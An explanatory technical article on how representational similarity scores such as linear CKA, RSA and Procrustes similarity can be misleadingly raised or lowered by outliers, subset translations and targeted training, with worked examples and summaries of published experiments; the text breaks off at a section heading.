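# How representational similarity scores for neural networks can be manipulated and misled

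## What do representational similarity scores measure, and what counts as fooling one?

A representational similarity score is a number that measures how similar two neural networks' internal responses to the same inputs are. Researchers use these scores to compare networks that differ in architecture, training data or random starting weights, and to compare artificial networks with brain recordings. The most common score in machine learning is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed for this purpose in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). High scores are a main source of evidence for convergence claims, which are published conclusions that separately trained networks, or networks and brains, come to represent inputs in similar ways. The strength of that evidence depends on what the scores compute and how much a score can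 change while the network's behaviour stays the same.

### Layers, activations and the matching problem

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit turns the numbers from the previous layer into a single number, its activation. When a researcher shows the network $n$ inputs, such as photographs, and records the activations in a layer with $p$ units, the result is an activation matrix, a table with one row per input and one column per unit. Each row is the layer's representation of one input.

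When two networks receive the same photographs, each row in one table of activations corresponds to the row for the same photograph in the other, but the columns, which represent units, have no such correspondence. The order of units within a layer is arbitrary, since swapping two units together with their connections does not change what the network computes. The layers may also differ in width. As Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) put it in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, a dimension of one network's hidden state has no counterpart in a second network, let alone in a cortical recording. Correlating column 7 of one table with column 7 of the other is therefore meaningless.

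Most scores avoid this problem in one of two ways, according to Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023). Some fit an explicit mapping from the units of one network to those of the other and measure how well it works. Others, including CKA, make a table for each network of how similar its responses to every pair of inputs are, and then compare the two tables.

### Linear CKA step by step

The calculation starts by centring: subtract from each column its mean, so that every unit averages zero over the inputs. Call the centred activation matrices of the two layers $X$ and $Y$. Next, form each layer's kernel matrix, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$. This is an $n \times n$ table whose entry for inputs $i$ and $j$ is the inner product of their rows. The entry is large and positive when the layer responds to both inputs by moving away from its average in the same direction, and negative when it moves in opposite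 directions. The units have now dropped out, and both networks have tables of the same size with the inputs in the same order. Linear CKA is the cosine between those tables, with each read as one long list of numbers:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}(XX^\top)_{ij}\,(YY^\top)_{ij}}{\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|YY^\top\|_F}=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

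Take four photographs: a black cat, a white cat, a black dog and a white dog. Network A has a layer with one unit, whose activations are 3, 3, 1, 1. It registers species and nothing else. Network B has a layer with two units. The activations of its species unit are 5, 5, 3, 3 and those of its colour unit are 2, 0, 2, 0. After centring, A's unit reads 1, 1, −1, −1, B's species unit reads the same, and B's colour unit reads 1, −1, 1, −1. The kernel matrices are

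$$XX^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&-1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\-1&-1&1&1\\-1&-1&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad YY^\top=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0&-2\\0&2&-2&0\\0&-2&2&0\\-2&0&0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the matching entries of the two tables and adding the products gives 16. The lengths of the tables are 4 and $\sqrt{32}\approx 5.66$, so linear CKA is $16/(4\times 5.66)\approx 0.71$.

### What one large component does to the score

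The formula has a second form that explains most of the trouble with it. The principal components of a layer are the directions along which its activations vary most across inputs, in descending order of variance. Write $\lambda_i$ for the amount of variance along the $i$-th component of $X$ and $\mu_j$ for the amount along the $j$-th component of $Y$. Each component also gives a list of the inputs' positions along it; let $\theta_{ij}$ be the angle between the list for $X$'s $i$-th component and the list for $Y$'s $j$-th. Kornblith and colleagues showed that

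$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\cos^2\theta_{ij}}{\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\lambda_i^2\;\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

Every pair of components, one from each layer, contributes its squared cosine, weighted by the product of the two variances. If the first component holds nearly all the variance in both layers, $\lambda_1\mu_1$ is much larger than every other product in the numerator, and the denominator tends to the same quantity. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) points out that the score then reduces to roughly $\cos^2\theta_{11}$, the squared cosine between the two first components. Whether the remaining components agree has almost no effect on the score. A few inputs with very large activations can create such a dominant component, which is why moving a small subset of inputs can change the score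 so much.

In the cats and dogs example, suppose we multiply B's colour unit by a factor $s$ and leave everything else alone. Species keeps a variance of 4, colour has a variance of $4s^2$, and the score becomes $1/\sqrt{1+s^4}$. At $s=3$ the score drops to 0.11, because colour is now B's first component and A does not encode colour. At $s=1/3$ it rises to 0.99. B contains the same information in both cases, since anyone with access to its two units can tell both species and colour without error.

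One way to tell whether a layer is at risk of this is to compute its participation ratio, $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, which measures its effective number of dimensions. The ratio is 1 when a single component holds all the variance and equals the number of components when they share it equally. For B's layer, it is 2 at $s=1$ and about 1.2 at $s=3$ or $s=1/3$.

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) partly connects linear CKA to what a network does, by showing that the score measures how well linear readouts from two layers agree on average over random tasks. Each task assigns a random target value to every input, and each layer gets the linear readout that best trades agreement with the targets, $z$, against the size of its own weights. The best readout from $X$ is proportional to $XX^\top z$. If the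 targets are uncorrelated across inputs, the average inner product of the two layers' readouts is proportional to the numerator of linear CKA, and normalizing by each layer's agreement with itself gives the score exactly. The task the network was built for is only one of these tasks, and it need not lie along the high-variance directions that dominate the average.

### Four other scores

**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** comes from neuroscience. It tabulates the dissimilarity of every pair of inputs within each system and correlates the two tables. The analyst chooses both the dissimilarity measure and the correlation measure, so RSA is a family of scores. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) proved that RSA with squared Euclidean distances equals linear CKA if the distance tables are centred and compared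 by cosine. Leaving out the centring raises the lowest possible score. For example, if three inputs are at 1, −1 and 0 in one layer and at 1, 1 and −2 in another, linear CKA is 0, but the uncentred cosine between the distance tables is 1/3. Williams notes that no arrangement of three points in a plane gives a lower value.

**Procrustes similarity** comes from rotating or reflecting one representation until it lies as close as possible to the other. The distance left over is $\min_Q\|XQ-Y\|_F$, where $Q$ ranges over rotations and reflections. The cosine form, normalized Bures similarity (NBS), is

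$$\mathrm{NBS}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_*}{\|X\|_F\,\|Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches space along its principal axes). CKA squares those values before adding them, and the difference matters for small components. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derived what happens when noise of equal variance replaces component $k$ of a layer. With many inputs, NBS between the original and the damaged copy falls by about $\lambda_k/\sum_i\lambda_i$, and CKA by about $\lambda_k^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$. For a layer whose two components hold 90 and 10 per cent of the variance, wiping out the smaller one costs NBS a tenth and CKA little more than a hundredth.

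**Linear predictivity** is the share of variance in one representation that a linear regression from the other explains. For predicting $X$ from $Y$, it is $R^2=1-\min_B\|X-YB\|_F^2/\|X\|_F^2$, where $B$ can be any matrix. The score depends on which representation is used to predict the other. The two units of representation B predict representation A's single unit perfectly, but A's unit explains only half of the variance in representation B at $s=1$.

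**The nearest-neighbour score** uses only local information. Each input has a list of its $k$ closest other inputs in each of the two representations. The score is the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on at least one list, averaged over all inputs.

The table lists each score for the cats and dogs and the changes that leave that score the same. "Rigid changes" means rotating or reflecting a representation, shifting it by a constant, or scaling it as a whole. RSA here uses squared Euclidean distances and Pearson correlation, and the nearest-neighbour score uses Euclidean distance with $k=1$.

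| Score | Same value after | Colour × 1/3 | Colour × 1 | Colour × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | rigid changes to either layer | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| RSA | rigid changes to either layer | 0.99 | 0.50 | −0.41 |
| NBS | rigid changes to either layer | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Linear predictivity, A from B | rigid changes to A, any invertible linear map of B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear predictivity, B from A | rigid changes to B, any invertible linear map of A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
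| Nearest-neighbour score | rigid changes to either layer | 1 | tie | 0 |

Stretching one unit is an invertible linear map but not a rigid change, and most of the columns differ for that reason alone. A score could be designed to ignore every invertible linear map of either layer, since the next layer's weights could always undo the map, but Kornblith and colleagues proved that such a score fails for wide layers. If two layers have at least as many units as there are inputs, and their activation matrices have full rank, some invertible map turns one into the other. The score must then give both the same similarity to any third representation, whatever they contain. They also argued that scale is informative, because networks trained from different starting points develop similar large components and training proceeds faster along high-variance directions.

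In 2019, they supported CKA with a test that used ten image classifiers with the same ten-layer architecture, trained from different random starts. They checked whether each layer's best match in another network was the layer at the same depth. With linear CKA, the match was correct 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 45.4 per cent for linear regression and at most 15.1 per cent for variants of canonical correlation analysis, a family built around invariance to linear maps. On transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, every score they tried passed. The test shows that CKA can rank layers within one kind of network, but not what a value of 0.9 or 0.3 means by itself or what unrelated representations would score by chance.

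Later work showed that similarity scores also depend on the choice of inputs, whatever formula is used. Khaous and Wisniewski used RSA to compare 27 representations of speech with the known acoustic layout of vowels in fifteen languages. Changing which vowel categories were compared, while keeping their number fixed, moved the gap between two representations by 0.146 on average, whereas the effect they were trying to measure was 0.0545. A different set of inputs can therefore reverse a comparison between models.

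### Three senses of "same function"

Much of the argument over these scores turns on networks that "do the same thing", and that phrase covers conditions of very different strength.

The strictest is identical outputs, meaning the same output numbers for the same input. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, list several changes to a network's weights that keep its outputs exactly the same. One is to reorder the units of a layer. Another applies to networks of rectified linear units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. In these networks, one can multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. One can also duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, or add a unit whose outgoing weights are zero. Reordering leaves every score in the table unchanged. The other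 changes can alter how much variance each feature contributes, and CKA changes as a result. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes the point for RSA that two networks with the same features in different numbers of copies can have arbitrarily different dissimilarity tables, and similar results hold for linear CKA.

Requiring identical predicted labels is a weaker condition. A classifier outputs a number for each class and predicts the class with the largest number, so the numbers can change a good deal before the label does. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to rearrange one network's activations for 1,024 images of handwritten digits into a picture of two elephants, without changing any predicted label on the training set.

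Equal accuracy is an even weaker form of similarity. Two classifiers that are each right on 90 per cent of inputs may make the same mistakes or entirely different ones. If their mistakes never overlap, they disagree on a fifth of all inputs. Two networks can also agree on every test image but disagree on unusual ones. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, treat equal accuracy and agreement on individual inputs as separate kinds of functional similarity, and warn that even close agreement on one set of inputs may only mean that the inputs were easy.

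If a manipulation makes a similarity score drop sharply while the network's outputs stay identical on every possible input, the score has responded to something the network's function does not depend on. If only accuracy stays the same, the network may have started to work differently, and the low score may be right.

### Two kinds of failure

A score is misleadingly low if it is low for two networks that compute the same function. In the cats and dogs example, suppose both networks report species. B does this by reading its species unit, subtracting a constant and giving its colour unit a weight of zero. The two networks' outputs on the four photographs are then identical at every value of $s$, but at $s=3$ their linear CKA is 0.11.

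A high score is misleading when the representations differ in content or in computation. At $s=1/3$, the same pair of layers scores 0.99 despite a difference in content, since only B distinguishes a black cat from a white one. Differences in computation are harder to show in four rows, but a score can miss them because it summarises the responses of a whole population of units, and units organised in different ways can produce the same summary. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) notes that RSA, CKA and Procrustes measures were never intended to show that two systems share a mechanism or a circuit.

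CKA is a cosine between kernel matrices, and in both examples the score is the correct cosine. The mistake is in what someone infers from it, so a low score for two networks with the same function is an error only if someone meant the score to track function. Kornblith and colleagues wanted a score that depends on the relative size of components, not one that ignores all function-preserving changes. By that standard, 0.11 is correct for a layer with nine tenths of its variance in colour. It is a mistake to read that score as evidence that the two networks solve the task differently, or to cite it as proof that CKA is broken.

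Braun and colleagues give a theoretical reason to treat similarity of representation and similarity of function as separate questions. In two-layer linear networks, where they could characterise every optimal solution exactly, the same function can arise from different hidden representations, and the same representation can support different functions. Klabunde and colleagues find that if two networks' outputs differ, and the final classification layer cannot account for the difference, their representations must differ at some layer. However, similar outputs do not guarantee similar representations. A high similarity score does not guarantee similar outputs either, because the score may ignore differences that matter for the networks being compared.

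## How can moving a few data points make identical representations look different?

Stretching a unit in the cats and dogs example changed its activation for every photograph. Moving the representations of only some inputs can lower the score just as far. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022, presented at ICLR 2023), Davari, Horoi and colleagues derived the exact size of this effect for large moves.

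A subset translation of a layer's activation matrix adds the same vector to the activations of some inputs and leaves the rest unchanged. If every input received the vector, centring would remove it, and linear CKA between the original and translated matrices would stay at 1. When only some inputs receive it, the two groups move relative to each other, but distances within each group stay the same.

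### The theorem and its derivation

Let $X$ be the centred activation matrix for $n$ inputs. A fraction $\rho$ of the inputs, the set $S$, stays put. The rest move a distance $c$ along a direction $v$ of length 1. Call the shifted copy $Y$, after centring it again. The theorem gives the score that linear CKA approaches as the distance grows:

$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|m_S\|^2}{E\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(X)}$$

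Here $m_S$ is the mean activation vector of the unmoved inputs, $E\|x\|^2$ is the average squared length of all the activation vectors, and $\mathrm{PR}(X)$ is the participation ratio of the original layer.

Davari and colleagues prove this by expanding the sums over all pairs of inputs, but matrices give a shorter route. Let $u$ be a column with one entry per input: $-(1-\rho)$ for an input that stays and $\rho$ for an input that moves. These entries add up to zero, so the shifted and centred copy is

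$$Y=X+c\,u v^\top$$

and its kernel matrix is

$$YY^\top=XX^\top+c\,(Xv\,u^\top+u\,v^\top X^\top)+c^2\,uu^\top$$

The last term grows with the square of the distance and eventually swamps the other two. It contains nothing except which inputs moved. Replacing $YY^\top$ with $uu^\top$ in the formula for linear CKA gives

$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^\top u\|^2}{\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|u\|^2}$$

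Substituting the values of three quantities gives the theorem. The squared length of $u$ is $n\rho(1-\rho)$. The vector $X^\top u$ is the sum of the moved inputs' original activations, which equals $-n\rho\,m_S$ because $X$ is centred. By the definition of the participation ratio, $\|XX^\top\|_F=n\,E\|x\|^2/\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(X)}$.

At a large enough distance, the score depends only on how strongly the original layer separated the inputs that moved from those that stayed, and not on the direction $v$. In the cats and dogs example, suppose the two dogs in network B move far away from the two cats, with the colour unit at its original scale. Half the inputs stay, their mean has a squared length of 1, the average squared length is 2 and the participation ratio is 2, so the limit is $1\times\tfrac12\times\sqrt2\approx 0.71$. This equals the earlier score between networks A and B, because the kernel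 matrix of the shifted B becomes a multiple of A's. If the two black animals move instead, the limit is again 0.71, since B originally separates colour as strongly as species. In network A, which ignores colour, moving the black animals drives the score to 0.

### One outlier, and classes that stay separable

The theorem holds for any fraction, since moving one group by $c$ has the same effect after centring as moving the other group by $-c$. If a single input $\hat x$ moves and all the others stay, the limit becomes

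$$\frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\|\hat x\|^2}{E\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(X)}$$

With tens of thousands of inputs, the first factor is tiny. The participation ratio cannot exceed $n-1$, so the limit for an input of typical length is at most $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, or 0.01 for 10,000 inputs. Davari and colleagues instead argue that the other factors are small too, because weight decay (a penalty on large weights during training) keeps activations small. This argument fails because shrinking every activation leaves the ratio of squared lengths unchanged.

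Another corollary assumes that a flat boundary separates the inputs that stay from the inputs that move, so that for some vector $w$ and number $k$, $w\cdot x\le k$ for the first group and $w\cdot x>k$ for the second. If $v$ is orthogonal to $w$, then $w\cdot(x+cv)=w\cdot x$, so every input stays the same distance from the boundary. The same linear classifier works with the same margins, but linear CKA still falls to the limit given by the theorem. Davari and colleagues consider this a serious defect because learning theory connects wide margins to good performance on new data. In their view, two representations that one classifier separates equally well are similar in a way that matters.

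The same algebra explains why the shift may not change the network's outputs. Each unit in the next layer computes a weighted sum of the activations it receives. If the unit's weights are orthogonal to $v$, the shift does not change this sum. If this holds for every unit in the next layer, and the shifted activations affect the output only through that layer, the network's outputs stay the same. A direction orthogonal to all of these weights always exists when the next layer has fewer units than the one before it.

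Adding a unit that responds strongly to one photograph and not at all to the others gives the representation a new coordinate in which that photograph lies far from the rest. If the unit's outgoing weights are zero, the network's outputs stay the same on every possible input. This construction needs care in networks that normalise activations between layers, as transformers do. Layer normalisation divides each input's activations by their spread across units, so a huge value in one unit shrinks all the others for that input and changes what the next layer receives.

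### How far the inputs have to move

The limit describes infinite distances, so it does not settle whether the effect matters in practice. When the shift is orthogonal to all the original activations, as with the extra unit, there is an exact formula for any distance. Write $L$ for the limit in the theorem and let

$$c_0=\frac{\sqrt{E\|x\|^2}}{\mathrm{PR}(X)^{1/4}\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}},\qquad t=(c/c_0)^2$$

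Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{1+Lt}{\sqrt{1+2Lt+t^2}}$$

If the moved inputs had an average close to zero before the shift, $L$ is close to zero and the score is approximately $1/\sqrt{1+(c/c_0)^4}$. As $c$ grows, the score barely changes at first, falls to 0.71 at $c = c_0$, and then drops quickly.

Suppose a layer has a participation ratio of 25 and a researcher records its activations for 10,000 inputs. Let one "norm" be the typical length of an activation vector, $\sqrt{E\|x\|^2}$. Then $c_0$ is about 45 norms for a single input, 14 for ten inputs moved together, 4.5 for a hundred and 1.5 for a thousand. Two inputs picked at random are about 1.4 norms apart, so a tenth of the inputs need to move only about as far as the typical distance between two inputs, while a single input has to move about thirty times that far.

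For one outlier, $c_0$ also grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs, $n$, so it falls from 45 norms with 10,000 inputs to 4.5 with 100. A single odd response can therefore matter much more in comparisons with brain recordings, which often use few stimuli because each one adds scanning or recording time.

### Eight readings of one outlier

Other scores react very differently to the same change. The table shows the effect of moving one of the 10,000 inputs in a direction orthogonal to all the original activations. The calculation assumes that the original activations are normally distributed with 25 components of equal variance, and that the moved input started with a typical length. The last column is three times $c_0$.

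| Score between original and copy | 10 norms | 45 norms | 134 norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Debiased linear CKA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RSA, squared distances, Pearson correlation | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| RSA, squared distances, rank correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| NBS | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Linear predictivity, original from copy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear predictivity, copy from original | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
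| Nearest-neighbour score, Euclidean, $k=10$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Linear CKA falls further than NBS because it squares the variance of each component. At 134 norms, the outlier raises the copy's total variance by a factor of 2.8, and NBS falls to about $1/\sqrt{2.8}$. The new component has 45 times the variance of any old one, and in the CKA formula its squared variance outweighs the squared variances of all the old components combined. NBS still tends to 0.01 if the outlier keeps moving away.

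RSA with Pearson correlation fails much earlier than CKA or rank-based RSA. Moving one input raises the squared distance in all 9,999 of its pairs by $c^2$. The centring step in CKA removes most of this shared increase. Ranks limit the damage because a pair can rise no higher than the top of the distance ranking, however far the input moves.

A regression that predicts the original from the copy gives the outlying coordinate a weight of zero and loses no accuracy. A regression in the opposite direction has to predict a coordinate that is large for one input and the same for all the others, and the original activations contain almost no information about it. The nearest-neighbour score falls by about 0.0001 if the analyst divides the number of shared neighbours by $k$, or by about 0.0002 if the analyst divides it by the number of inputs on at least one of the two lists. The drop is small because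 the shift adds the same amount to all the moved input's squared distances, so that input keeps its old neighbours, and only the few inputs that had it on their lists get a new neighbour.

The result in the second row is a side effect of a correction for a different problem. With many units and few inputs, ordinary linear CKA approaches 1 even for random, unrelated matrices, so *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends a debiased version. This version leaves out the diagonal of the kernel matrix, which holds each input's similarity to itself. Before centring, a single orthogonal outlier changes only its own diagonal entry. The protection fails if two inputs move together, because their similarity to each other lies off the diagonal, and the debiased score at 134 norms is then about 0.08.

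An outlier can also raise a score. Two unrelated layers with the properties assumed for the table have an ordinary linear CKA of about 0.0025. If the same input moves 134 norms away in both layers, the score rises to 0.99 because the two kernel matrices now share one enormous component. A shared outlier is more worrying for convergence claims, since an outlier in only one network makes the two look less alike.

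### Two experiments from 2022, and a repeat from 2026

Davari and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points uniformly from a 1,000-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and another 10,000 from an identical cube centred 1.1 away along the first axis, so the two cubes did not overlap. They then moved the second cube in a random direction. Linear CKA between the original and altered data quickly fell below 0.2.

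The theorem gives a limit of about 0.11 for this arrangement, and the score should pass 0.2 at a distance of about 11. That distance is large compared with the initial gap between the cubes, but only slightly more than the typical length of a point's activation vector, which is about 9 because small deviations in 1,000 dimensions add up. The original layer also separates the two groups only weakly. The direction between the cubes is one of 1,000 and accounts for less than half a per cent of the total variance.

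They also tried CKA with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which replaces the inner product of two inputs with $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between them. The bandwidth $\sigma$ determines how quickly similarity fades with distance, and researchers usually set it to a multiple of the median distance. When the bandwidth was 1 or 0.5 times the median, RBF CKA dropped as linear CKA had. At 0.2 times the median, the shift had no effect.

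In this experiment, that last result is probably an artefact of the narrow kernel rather than a remedy. Nearly all the distances inside a cube are close to 13. With a bandwidth of 0.2 times that, the kernel value for two different points is $\exp(-12.5)$, or about four millionths, while the value for a point and itself is 1. The kernel matrix is therefore almost the identity matrix, so two unrelated clouds of this kind would also score close to 1. Davari and colleagues warn that such narrow bandwidths capture only very local and possibly trivial relationships.

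The narrow kernel is more informative in real image models. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) used it to measure local similarity and found that its scores depended slightly more on which images were sampled than linear CKA's scores did, even though each sample had 30,000 images for the narrow kernel and 10,000 for linear CKA.

In the second experiment, Davari and colleagues took a nine-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and recorded the activations of the last layer before the output for 10,000 training images. They fitted a support vector machine, a linear classifier with wide margins between classes, to these activations, and it classified about 91 per cent of the images correctly. They then shifted the activations of one whole class in a direction that crossed none of the classifier's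 boundaries. Linear CKA between the original and shifted activations quickly fell to about zero, although a single linear classifier still labelled more than 90 per cent of the images correctly in both versions.

In this test, the researchers edited the table of activations, not the network's weights, so the edit preserves the labels that a newly fitted classifier assigns. They did not test whether training would produce such a shift. The theorem also shows that moving one class does not always lower linear CKA this much. Consider a layer in which every image of a class has the same activations and the ten class means are equally far apart. As one class moves farther away, linear CKA tends to 1/3, because the original layer already set that class apart. Linear CKA can fall to zero only if the layer's largest components have little to do with the class that moved.

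Davari and colleagues also moved one image at a time in the same activations and averaged the results over ten images. The score again became very low, but only at distances they call relatively high. The worked example predicts this difference between moving a class and moving a single point.

Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) repeated the outlier test with a more recent architecture in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*. They used two datasets: 1,000 artificial points in 50 dimensions, and a vision transformer's representations of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They moved 2 per cent of the inputs, each in its own random direction, and increased the distance in steps measured against the average distance between inputs. Linear CKA eventually dropped to near zero on both datasets, even though 98 per cent of the inputs had not moved.

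The nearest-neighbour score also dropped to near zero, which seems to contradict the table above. This happened because the standard implementation that Soares and colleagues used ranks neighbours by inner product, and an input with very large activations has a very large inner product with every input on the same side of the origin. The artificial dataset had 20 outliers, so a typical input had about ten of them on its side, enough to fill its list of ten neighbours. When Soares and colleagues ranked neighbours by Euclidean distance instead, the score stayed near 1.

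Published uses of the nearest-neighbour score often include steps that limit this problem. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), which re-examines evidence that image and text models converge, clamps activations at a threshold based on the 95th percentile of their norms. It also scales vectors to the same length before searching for neighbours, which is equivalent to ranking them by angle. An input can then no longer become a neighbour of every other input merely because its activations are large. Whether a nearest-neighbour result is robust to outliers therefore depends on preprocessing details that readers cannot infer from the score's name.

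Soares and colleagues propose the Triplet Similarity Index, the fraction of triplets A, B and C for which two representations agree on whether A is closer to B or to C. If 2 per cent of the inputs move, about $0.98^3$, or 94 per cent, of the triplets contain no moved input. The index between the original representation and the altered copy cannot fall below that fraction, however far the inputs move, and in their tests it stayed close to it.

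### Do the large distances blunt the criticism?

Simple checks can partly detect a single outlier. A researcher who plots the lengths of the activation vectors, or recomputes the score without the few largest inputs, will find a vector 45 times the typical length in minutes. The participation ratio is less sensitive. In the worked example, an outlier 45 times the typical length lowers the ratio from 25 to about 18, when CKA has already lost almost a third of its value. At 134 times the typical length, the ratio falls to 2.4.

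Davari and colleagues similarly concede that some of the transformations they study may not occur in many applications, and they write that they do not mean to discredit linear CKA or the work that relies on it. They are most concerned about models whose training procedure is unknown or uncontrolled, such as pretrained models downloaded from the internet.

However, the objection about distance does not apply to larger groups. When a tenth of the inputs move, a shift of one and a half norms is enough, and a layer can easily place a class of images that far from the rest. Large outliers also occur without tampering. Nguyen and colleagues found that small groups of dominant datapoints arise when large networks are trained normally.

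A lower score after these moderate shifts is not necessarily an error, just as 0.11 was a correct score for the layer dominated by colour. A strong new component that separates a tenth of the inputs from the rest changes the layer's geometry, and the low score is misleading only if someone treats it as evidence about the network's function.

A score that ignores the translation of a subset of points can also miss changes in which classes a network treats as related. Soares and colleagues describe three tight clusters of inputs, the third much closer to the first than to the second. The clusters could be cars, cats and trucks, with the trucks near the cars. If all the trucks move next to the cats, every input keeps the same nearest neighbours, provided the neighbour lists are shorter than a cluster, so the nearest-neighbour score remains exactly 1. Linear CKA can detect this kind of rearrangement.

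Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures together, including Procrustes similarity. A single outlier lowers both Procrustes similarity and CKA, though Procrustes similarity falls more slowly, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that outliers did not cause the result. Agreement with a measure that a few inputs cannot dominate is stronger evidence.

Jones and colleagues reported in 2022 that image classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes to their inputs have very similar representations according to linear CKA. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) cites CKA's sensitivity to subset translation as one reason for doubt, and compares the result with those of other measures that assess similarity in different ways. The measures broadly agreed on a fixed dataset, so the relation between robustness and similarity is unlikely to be an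 artefact of CKA.

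## Can a network be trained to show any similarity pattern while keeping its accuracy?

In the same 2022 work, Davari and colleagues changed the networks' weights as well as tables of activations. They trained image classifiers towards similarity scores chosen in advance, and in most cases accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

The scores they targeted form a CKA map, a square table that compares a network's layers with each other. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the CKA between layers $i$ and $j$ on the same inputs, so the table is symmetric and has ones on its diagonal. Researchers use these maps to compare architectures. In 2021, for example, Raghu and colleagues used them to argue that vision transformers have more uniform representations across layers than convolutional networks do.

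### Training towards a chosen map

Let $M$ be the network's current map and $T$ the target. The training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{distill}}+\lambda\sum_{i,j}\ln\cosh\left(M_{ij}-T_{ij}\right)$$

The first term is a distillation loss, which penalises differences between the new network's output probabilities and the original's on the same images. The second term pulls each entry of the map towards its target. Two CKA scores differ by at most 1, so $\ln\cosh$ of their difference is close to half its square.

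The weight $\lambda$ balances the two goals. It starts at 500, and the algorithm adjusts it by comparing accuracy on validation images with the original accuracy. If accuracy has dropped by more than a set tolerance, the algorithm multiplies $\lambda$ by 0.8 to favour the outputs. Otherwise it divides $\lambda$ by 0.8 to favour the map. Because $\lambda$ keeps growing until accuracy drops past the tolerance, the size of a small accuracy loss partly reflects the tolerance the researchers chose.

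The table gives test accuracy in per cent for three targets. The convolutional network's map covers eight of its nine layers. RBF bandwidths are again multiples of the median distance.

| Network and score | Original | First and last layer similar | All layers similar | All layers dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, linear CKA | 85.9 | 85.4 | 85.5 | 85.4 |
| Convolutional, RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.8 | 85.9 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 84.3 |
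| Convolutional, RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.4 | 85.9 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 81.7 |
| Convolutional, RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.2 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.4 | 85.3 |
| Vision transformer | 88.7 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 85.2 |

With linear CKA, the convolutional network lost at most half a percentage point of accuracy on any target, or 50 of the 10,000 test images. The large accuracy losses all came from making every layer dissimilar. In a transformer, each block adds its output to a running sum and passes the sum on, which may make it harder to make neighbouring blocks dissimilar. Davari and colleagues say the RBF scores can be manipulated only where they are meaningful to begin with, so the row for the narrowest kernel means little.

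Drawings also served as targets. Networks with maps that resembled a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, and a sword had accuracies between 85.3 and 85.7 per cent. Allowing a larger loss of accuracy made the maps look more like the drawings.

Not every pattern is possible, because CKA is a cosine between kernel matrices, so the scores in a similarity map constrain one another. If layer 1 scores 0.9 with layer 2, and layer 2 scores 0.9 with layer 3, then layers 1 and 3 must score at least 0.62, because the angle between them is at most twice the angle whose cosine is 0.9. Training can only approximate a target pattern that breaks this rule.

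Wide networks often have a block structure, a large square of high similarity scores among their later layers. Nguyen and colleagues had used it to draw conclusions about how width and depth affect what networks learn. Davari and colleagues took ResNet-34 image classifiers with two, four and five times the usual width and trained them to match the similarity map of the narrow version, which removed the block structure. Accuracy went from 93.9 to 93.3 per cent at twice the usual width, from 93.7 to 94.1 at four times and from 93.7 to 93.2 at five times.

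A second family of networks shows more clearly that the map is a poor guide to performance. A network ten times as wide as the narrow one still classified 92.0 per cent of images correctly, down from 92.3, when its map was close to the narrow network's. The narrow network classified only 85.9 per cent correctly.

When Davari and colleagues recomputed the altered ResNets' maps on microscope images of lymph node tissue, a different kind of image from those used in training, the maps still resembled the narrow network's map. Testing a model on unfamiliar inputs would therefore not have exposed the manipulation.

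### How the training changed the scores

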